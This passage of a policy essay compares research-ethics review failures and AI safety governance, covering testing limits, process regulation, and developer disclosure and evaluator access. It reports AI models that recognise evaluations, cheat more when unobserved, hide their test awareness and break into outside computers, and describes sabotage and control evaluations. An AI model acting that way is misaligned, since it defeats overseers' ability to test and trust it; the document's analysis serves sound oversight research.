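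The application relied on a few published studies, in which about 20 people had inhaled hexamethonium, as evidence that the drug was safe. The committee approved the study in September 2000. The consent form called hexamethonium a medication and did not tell volunteers that inhaling it was experimental.

Togias had searched PubMed, the main online index of medical papers, which then went back only to 1966. The reports of lung damage that Togias and the committee both missed dated from the 1950s.

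The first volunteer inhaled the drug in April 2001 and developed a cough and shortness of breath that lasted about a week. Togias did not report this to the committee. On 4 May, Roche, a technician at the university's asthma centre, inhaled about a gram. She was coughing the next day and in hospital within a week, and she died on 2 June.

Recent textbooks had also described the link to lung damage. OHRP investigated and found that Hopkins committees did not individually discuss most new studies at a full meeting. In July it suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, but soon let much of it resume.

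The committee's file on the study held an application, references on safety, a consent form and an approval. An auditor checking that the paperwork was complete might have found little to criticise. The file did not mention the reports from the 1950s, which nobody had found, or the first volunteer's cough, which nobody had reported. OHRP could see what was wrong with the approval only by comparing the file with the medical literature and with what had happened in the laboratory.

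Roche's case is also one of the better arguments for openness. After her death, medical librarians discussing the case online soon found the older reports. If Hopkins had published the safety evidence before the trial, one of them might have found those reports in time. Publishing the minutes alone would have been much less useful, because an outsider needed to know which drug the volunteers would inhale, how, and which papers the researchers had relied on. Even full publication would not have revealed the ill effects that researchers in San Francisco had seen in volunteers who inhaled the drug in 1978, because those researchers had not mentioned them in print.

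Committees sometimes have the relevant warning and fail to pass it on. Kutz describes a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever, kidney failure and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of these serious side effects, but the committee had not made sure that participants knew about them.

### Certificates, inspections and minutes

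GAO's investigators also tested the official paperwork that is supposed to show a committee is genuine. They invented a committee, registered it with the US health department through an online form, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the fake committee its plans for a new site in a trial involving invasive surgery. The investigators declined the work and destroyed the documents.

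They then applied for an assurance, a formal commitment to ethical rules that an institution needs before it can receive federal money for research on people. The department approved one for the fake device company, with the fake committee as its reviewer. The law required officials to consider whether the committee was adequate, but three employees were handling about 600 registrations and applications a month, and they did not check whether the information was true. Officials said the department would probably catch a fraud later, when the company applied for money. But the company could benefit from the assurance without applying for money. It put its assurance number on its website, and representatives of one committee that rejected the gel said this had made the company more credible.

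Coast approved the gel despite its credentials, which were better than the fake committee's. Its website claimed a "triple check" for quality, and it had approved trials for major drug companies. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* (2009) reports that Coast planned to transfer its trials to "other accredited" committees, which implies that Coast was accredited too.

Ordinary inspection had already found a different fault at Coast. *FDA briefly suspends IRB's ability to do expedited reviews* describes an earlier warning letter about an advertisement for trial volunteers. Coast's board had rejected the advertisement as coercive, but the chief executive at the time then appointed a new board member and told him to review it alone. Inspectors could discover this from records because Coast had broken procedural rules. With the gel, the board met, discussed the study,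 asked for changes and voted, but it judged the study badly.

Coast's minutes would still have helped an outsider who saw them in time, because they showed that the board was relying on FDA clearance. GAO's investigators had invented that clearance and knew it was false, but anyone else could have found out by looking it up. The minutes would have prevented a trial only if someone had done so.

These tests are old, and Goldman and Katz's dates back more than 40 years. Committees have changed since, and more American committees have had to register since July 2009. GAO returned to the subject in 2023, but it relied on inspection data and interviews, so it could not tell whether committees had become better at spotting a dangerous plan. Larger tests would be needed to find out. Even if 29 randomly chosen committees all refused a flawed study, the tester could be 95% confident only that fewer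 than one committee in ten would approve it.

The flaws in these tests may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. GAO's gel was so badly documented that two committees saw the problem at once, whereas the application for the Hopkins study looked respectable and came from an experienced researcher. A test closer to the Hopkins case would use a well-written plan for a drug whose dangers appear only in old papers that the plan does not cite, so that a committee could catch the flaw only by looking beyond the documents it received.

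## When safety cannot be measured in advance and rules about process take its place

GAO could judge ethics committees by their answers because its investigators knew that the gel's safety claims were false. Nobody knows that much about how an AI model will behave over its next hundred million uses. Testing reduces the uncertainty, but it can leave far too much about rare and severe failures. Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago and decided to rely partly on how carefully people had built it. Their reasoning is the best argument for relying on process in AI safety, and it starts from how little anyone can conclude from a clean test record.

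### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a tester runs a model n times and sees no failures. If each run independently has the same chance p of failing, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the highest plausible failure rate is the one at which n clean runs would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

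Ten thousand clean runs therefore cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The true rate could be zero, but lowering the upper limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses would take 300 million clean runs.

Real tests usually prove less than this because their runs are not independent. If a tester tries 100 prompts 100 times each, the runs may count for little more than 100 independent trials, which would put the limit near 3%. The calculation breaks down completely against attackers, because someone who finds one prompt that defeats a safeguard can reuse and share it. A low failure rate on ordinary prompts therefore offers little protection.

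Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similarly discouraging result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about 50%.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft system for very rare failures. Suppose the system must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy of a system that barely met this standard would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

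Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much. In one experimental program, removing six bugs brought the failure rate below one input in 1,000. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. Some AI tests are similarly fast because a developer can run many copies of a model at once, and hundreds of millions of short conversations may be affordable if software can grade them. The exception is less useful for tasks that take days or depend on how real people respond. Butler and Finelli also point out that deciding whether an answer is right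 often takes much longer than producing it.

### Why aviation accepted process

The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178B (1992), requires developers to meet a list of objectives, such as tracing each requirement to the code and tests that cover it, rather than prove a failure rate. The list is longer for software whose failure would have worse consequences.

An example shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose reviewers think there is a 90% chance that a safeguard is free of a certain flaw, and that a flawed safeguard would fail on average once in 10,000 runs. After 10,000 clean runs, their confidence should rise to 96%. If they had started at 50%, the same runs would have raised it only to 73%. When testing can't go far enough, much of the final confidence has to come from what reviewers knew beforehand, including how the developers worked, and ignoring that information would make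 their estimate worse.

It is hard to decide whether a good process justifies 90% confidence or 50%. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone knew how strongly good development practice predicts very high reliability. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but that is partly because of pilots, maintenance and backup systems. Following a process can also lead people to ask the wrong question. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the software that repeatedly pushed the nose down was responding to a faulty sensor reading as Boeing had designed it to. Checking the code against the design would not have revealed that the design was dangerous.

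Following a standard is also a poor excuse for not measuring what one can. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warned that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. One of its pre-release tests was of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

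A model can consider that it might be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. But when Anthropic used tools to read a model's internal states, it linked awareness of testing to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

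Outside experiments have produced conflicting results about the direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

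Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Testers could allow for a bias if they knew its direction, but these results suggest that the direction depends on the model and on what it infers the testers want.

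More runs do not remove this kind of error. Ten million clean runs can show that a model very rarely misbehaves when it suspects a test, and still reveal almost nothing about how often it misbehaves when it does not suspect one.

Testers also cannot rely on the model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

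Testers have tried to make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated coding work that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. But *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that in later tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, every model classified all the transcripts as evaluations when testers asked afterwards. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models would say the same about real transcripts. Still, when two Anthropic models made no spontaneous attempt at sabotage, the UK AI Security Institute declined to conclude that they never would, because the models might have recognised the tests and the institute had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

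Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues more broadly that disclosure can remedy trade secrecy but becomes less effective once a system can game its own evaluation. The evidence is thin, since Rost alone rated the six governance arrangements in the study and presents the patterns as hypotheses. But the argument counts against relying on process, because a panel that follows every rule will still reach the wrong answer if the model has misled the people who tested it.

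### Tests that wear out and uses that change

When a model gets full marks on a test of a dangerous skill, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the score is only a lower bound on its ability. METR estimates that the length of software task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Developers could once argue that a model was safe because it failed the tests. When it starts passing them, they have to argue that its safeguards will hold or that it won't choose to do harm, and both are harder to establish.

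A test result also applies only to the kind of use the testers sampled. After release, people connect the model to new tools and give it longer tasks, so its failure rate can rise even if the model doesn't change.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes studying real conversations as well as test prompts, which can be narrow or recognisable as tests. This should make the sample more realistic. But before a model is released, the available conversations are with older models, and people may ask a more capable model for things they never thought to ask its predecessor for.

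### The release that never happened

A company that blocks a release does not find out whether the model would have done harm, whereas if it approves a dangerous model, the damage may eventually reveal the mistake. Accident counts would not help outsiders tell a panel that blocked every model from one that blocked only the dangerous ones, because neither panel would have any accidents on its record. Ethics committees have the same difficulty with the studies they reject.

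Judges who refuse bail never see what the defendant would have done if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem because courts assign cases to strict and lenient judges more or less at random. Researchers can learn about the people a strict judge would have jailed by looking at similar people whom a lenient judge released. No one assigns AI models to strict and lenient panels at random, and even if someone did, there are too few major releases for such a comparison.

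Releasing a model in stages provides some of the missing information. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. The company released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The danger therefore seems to have been smaller than OpenAI feared, although waiting may still have been sensible given what it knew in February. Staging works best for harms that are visible on a small scale and that the company can stop, and it is a poor way to learn about a catastrophe.

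### When regulators should mandate planning

Regulators who can't measure safety still have to decide what to require. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three approaches. A technology rule specifies the equipment or methods firms must use. A performance rule sets a result and lets firms decide how to achieve it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces this idea to the Code of Hammurabi, under which a builder could be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. A planning rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, requires firms to study their own risks and write down how they will control them.

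Which approach is best depends on whether regulators can measure results and how much the firms resemble each other.

| | Firms are alike | Firms differ |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can measure results | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| Regulators can't easily measure results | Technology rules | Planning rules |

Food safety belongs in the bottom right cell of the table. Inspectors can't test every sausage for bacteria, and a sausage factory and a cannery need different precautions. American meat and poultry plants must therefore identify where contamination could occur, set limits for each point, and record whether they stayed within them.

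Frontier AI mostly fits this category too. Nobody can measure the risk of a rare catastrophe before a release. Although there are only a few leading developers, their models, safeguards and customers differ and can change within months. A rule requiring specific technology could soon be out of date, or could force every company to share the same weakness. The developers also know far more about their systems than any government does. California's law regulates process instead, holding large developers to their own safety frameworks without setting a maximum level of risk.

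The match is worse for motives. A firm is more likely to plan seriously if it gains from finding its own problems, as a factory does when it discovers it is wasting expensive chemicals. An AI developer loses money from a delay but would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, so it has some reason to write a plan that looks careful but rarely stops anything.

Officials must be able to recognise such a plan. Coglianese and Lazer warn that planning rules require regulators to intervene at several stages and that "good management" is ambiguous. AI auditors are still far from resolving that ambiguity. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit. The conditions in the table can therefore explain why a government might choose planning rules for AI, but they don't show that the rules will make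 anyone safer.

### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

Even in fields where governments have required planning for years, the evidence is limited. Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted that research had lagged behind the growing use of such rules, with relatively few empirical studies and little effort to combine their results.

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) is one of the most informative studies of rules about process. Fourteen American states had required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. In Massachusetts, for example, large users of toxic chemicals had to track them through the factory and look for ways to use less. A state-certified planner had to approve the plan, but the factory did not have to carry it out.

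Bennear used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at those subject to these laws with changes at the others. The laws were associated with a drop of nearly 30% in reported toxic releases. The effect seemed to last about six years, perhaps because plants made the cheapest improvements first.

Other explanations are possible. States chose whether to adopt these laws, and those that did may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. Plants estimated their own releases and only had to report chemicals they used above a certain amount, so a plant that dropped just below that threshold disappeared from the data while still polluting. In a 2008 paper, Bennear calculated that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in Massachusetts. Total weight is also a crude measure of danger, since a plant could release fewer pounds of something more toxic.

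Even after allowing for all this, mandatory planning probably did some good. It also had advantages that AI safety plans lack. Managers could weigh the chemicals they bought, and using less of them saved money.

### The surgical checklist

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. Before the operation, for example, the team confirmed the patient's identity and checked that any necessary antibiotics had been given. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate had fallen by almost half. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) then compared the three months before 101 Ontario hospitals introduced the checklist with the three months after.

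| Study | Operations | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 7,688 | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 215,711 | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives, but the study practically rules out an effect as large as the one Haynes and colleagues found.

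The eight-hospital study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements could have reduced deaths, and surgical teams may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Haynes and colleagues found no sign that observers' presence explained the results but could not rule out every such influence. The hospitals had also volunteered, and some started with high death rates, so they had more room to improve.

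The Ontario study may have understated the checklist's effect, because it included many low-risk operations and three months is a short time to change how a surgical team works. Lucian Leape, a physician who studied medical errors, offered a simpler explanation in an editorial published with the study. He wrote that the checklist probably failed because staff did not use it. Ontario's figures showed that it was used in nearly every operation, but the hospitals themselves supplied those figures.

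A study at a children's hospital in Texas shows how misleading such reports can be. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations for which the hospital had recorded 100% compliance with the 13 checks due before the first incision. None of the operations included all 13 checks, and the teams performed 4 on average.

A stronger test came from Norway, where Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths also fell, from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could have been due to chance. The random order makes it harder to attribute the fall in complications to other improvements, though the study covered only two hospitals.

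### What separated the successes

The checklist included steps that doctors already had good reason to think would help. Giving antibiotics shortly before surgery prevents infections, and in the eight-hospital study the share of patients who got them at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. Researchers could therefore trace the effect of the checklist on what staff did and then on patients' outcomes. Ontario's published figures showed only that a team had used the checklist, which is easy to report and may not change what anyone does.

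The pollution laws required factories to measure something physical, so managers could see whether a change had worked. If nobody compares a plan with its results, it can stay wrong for years. Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen's *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism* recommends building regulation around this kind of feedback. Local bodies would set their own targets and report their performance, and regulators would use the reports to revise the minimum standards for everyone.

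These comparisons can't prove which feature made the difference, because the studies also varied in their patients, length and design. But they suggest that AI regulators should care much more about whether a company took a precaution, and whether it worked, than about whether the company has a policy requiring it.

An auditor can check many facts about safeguards and testing even when the overall risk can't be checked. These include whether a safeguard was switched on, whether the released model was the one the testers examined, and whether a monitor flagged a forbidden action planted as a test. OpenAI has proposed that outside evaluators treat the strength of a safeguard as a separate claim and explain how they checked that the result was valid.

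Isolation from the internet is another example. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its records and found that a misconfiguration had left certain hacking tests connected to the internet when the company believed they were offline. A regulator can require a working barrier, and have someone try to get through it, without a theory of catastrophic risk. After an incident in its own testing, the UK AI Security Institute committed to tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of its test designs before it resumed its riskiest work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Outsiders could check whether the controls and monitoring are in place, but judging whether the redesigned tests are good enough is harder.

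The rule of three is much more useful for these questions than for catastrophes. Suppose an auditor picks 300,000 sessions at random from a developer's logs and finds that the monitor was running in every one. The auditor can then be 95% confident that it was off in fewer than one session in 100,000, provided that nobody, including the model, could alter the logs. To learn whether the monitor catches violations, the auditor would have to plant some and count how many it missed.

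## What AI developers disclose about safety decisions, and who controls it

An auditor can sample a developer's logs only with permission, which usually has to come from the developer. Governments have begun to demand more disclosure, but as of December 2026 the public still learns about most safety decisions from documents the companies write or from outside evaluators who work under terms the companies set. Companies publish a lot about their rules, a fair amount of evidence and some results, but very little about their deliberations.

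### Rules, evidence and results

Developers' safety frameworks set the rules for safety decisions, including how far outsiders take part. *Transparency in AI Lab Governance* (Nallagundla, 2025) compared the 2025 versions and found OpenAI's approach more discretionary than Anthropic's. OpenAI would have third parties evaluate a model when a release warranted it and testing was available and feasible. Anthropic promised that about once a year it would commission an outside review of whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Such a review could reveal that a company had skipped a required test, but probably not that a test measures the wrong thing.

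Most of the published evidence is in system cards and, at Anthropic, in risk reports. A risk report is a periodic argument that the risk from a company's models is at a stated level. Making the argument explicit lets critics challenge it. METR (2026), for instance, thought that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-assisted research. Only a summary of OpenAI's comparable argument for Astra is public.

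Developers disclose results mainly by correcting system cards and reporting incidents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. These admissions are valuable but cover only incidents that somebody noticed.

### Votes, objections and rejected options

Neither company routinely publishes minutes, votes, dissents or the options its leaders rejected. After Astra's release, outsiders knew what the Safety Advisory Group was for and what OpenAI's leadership had concluded, but not whether the group had been unanimous or whether anyone had argued for a longer delay.

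There are partial exceptions. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, together with a critique by an internal team and an outside review by METR. Readers could see some of the company's internal argument, although the internal critics were people whose job was to criticise. Outsiders also know of at least one option that OpenAI rejected, releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would have noticed anyway that the model had not been released.

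Some decisions are hard to recognise even when a company discloses them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that when Astra refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it preferred overestimating a dangerous ability to missing one. That choice is defensible, but nothing in the system card distinguished it from a technical step. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Lena argues that more evaluators and better science would not settle such questions by themselves, and that outsiders can't contest a judgement they don't recognise as one.

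In 2026, Anthropic let more people see the evidence but did not open its deliberations to the public. It began circulating unredacted risk reports to its staff and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to require an outside review. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. Staff who work with a safeguard every day may spot a false claim about it that no outsider could, though most of them also gain if the company does well. The trust's power matters most when executives don't want a review. But the public will learn about objections from staff or trustees only if someone publishes them.

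### What governments demand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risk from models they use internally. The law bans materially false statements about these risks and protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the originals for five years.

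*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the thinking behind this design. The state trusts companies to choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them because the companies have much of the expertise, while government bodies verify what they claim. Lawmakers also wanted evidence for future policy, since they might entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting.

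So far the law does more to check whether companies keep their promises than whether those promises are good enough. It does not require an independent audit or give state officials a general right to test a model. Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also treat the amount of detail in a framework as an open question. Detail matters because it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

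Anthropic had proposed a similar design in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). Developers would publish a framework and system cards and certify their own compliance, and lying about compliance would be illegal. The company opposed rigid government standards because evaluation methods can go out of date within months. That is a fair objection to fixed tests, but it doesn't justify self-certification, because an outside auditor could check compliance with a flexible framework just as well.

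Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It could therefore test whether a safeguard works, which California's officials have no general power to do.

Even when a model can be tested, someone has to decide what counts as passing. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Martino Lena says lets them decide what is relevant and how much to justify. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements, and each developer to explain its choice at each one. Regulators could then compare companies and question the outliers. This would make some deliberation public without dictating what developers decide,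 although a developer could still write a tidy justification after the decision.

At the federal level, the United States relies on a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines they accepted in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet the December requirement to hire an auditor by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything.

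| | Does a process exist? | Did the company follow it? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Checked through published frameworks | Partly checked, through penalties and protection for whistleblowers | Barely checked, though incident reports may reveal failures |
| EU AI Act | Checked through documents the Commission can demand | Checked if the Commission investigates | Can be checked, because the Commission can run its own evaluations |
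| US voluntary accord | Checked through dated commitments | Partly checked, if the board committees meet | Checked only if a company has its auditor test this |

### Who decides what outsiders see

Evaluators usually need a developer's help to study its models in depth. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models' abilities since 2023, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems that anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, which removes one conflict of interest, but it does accept access to the models and free use of them, which a developer could withdraw.

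Developers have set different terms for what METR can publish about its evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers decided which confidential facts could appear in the public report. A veto over particular facts is less worrying than a veto over the whole text, because a company could use the latter to soften a conclusion without readers knowing.

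In October 2026, METR published a statement of its approach that partly addresses this problem. A company may still redact confidential information, but METR keeps the right to disclose the redaction and to say whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know that the conclusions rest largely on evidence they can't see, and that other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently.

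An evaluator who has seen the unredacted report can judge whether the redactions are reasonable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and considered the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's own disagreements with the report. There were only five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to protecting intellectual property, and METR thought it had labelled those four appropriately. Such a judgement lets readers tell whether a company is withholding a few trade secrets or hiding the weak points in its argument.

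Developers also control when evaluators get access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every serious attack found so far, but the institute could not verify this. An evaluator with generous access to an earlier version may still learn little about the version that people will use.

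Outside assessors may also have to wait for the company before they publish. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI's principles for these assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers also commonly give software companies time to fix flaws, since announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that the company's safety argument is wrong, because attackers can't do much with that and the public may need to know it at once.

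### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar pledge, and in October its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving such access to a METR team. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

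| Evaluator | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
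| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.

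Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board committee will get the full findings. This is a serious gap because a company's most capable model may be used internally for months before release, or never be released, and could still harm people outside the company if it escaped control.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule on how Apollo Research can use conversations with OpenAI employees. If an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony that could reveal an overruled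 objection. If the objection was raised in a meeting, there may be no other evidence of it.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

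Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the programme as valuable work by credible organisations, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to accept it. But he agrees that it does not fulfil the promise, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He is most doubtful about Goodfire, whose role he thinks looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

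The restrictions limit evaluators' access to deliberation much more than their access to evidence. Evaluators can examine models, training records and monitoring systems that outsiders have rarely seen, and may well find dangers that OpenAI missed. But they would learn about dissent mostly from conversations and messages, where their access is weakest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential to the arrangement. That right should at least keep readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a full one.

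### Reasons for withholding

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It gave METR a further reason for its redactions in November, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Security is a strong reason to withhold working attacks and the details of safeguards. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason from the public's point of view, but a developer that had to disclose its training methods might stop letting evaluators examine them. The concern about accelerating rivals is harder to assess, because secrecy on those grounds serves both safety and profit. If AI is speeding up a company's research, disclosing the techniques responsible would help its competitors move faster too.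 But the public needs to know about the speed-up to judge how much time remains to prepare for more dangerous models.

None of these reasons justifies hiding how many reviewers objected to a release. The risk of making reviewers less candid is a better reason, but only for withholding their names.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Even an evaluator with full access would struggle to verify many of the companies' safety claims. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that claims about the risk of losing control of AI are far too general to confirm or refute. For example, if a company says that its monitoring makes serious sabotage unlikely, an auditor would first have to ask what counts as serious, how low a probability "unlikely" means, and which kinds of sabotage the monitor has caught.

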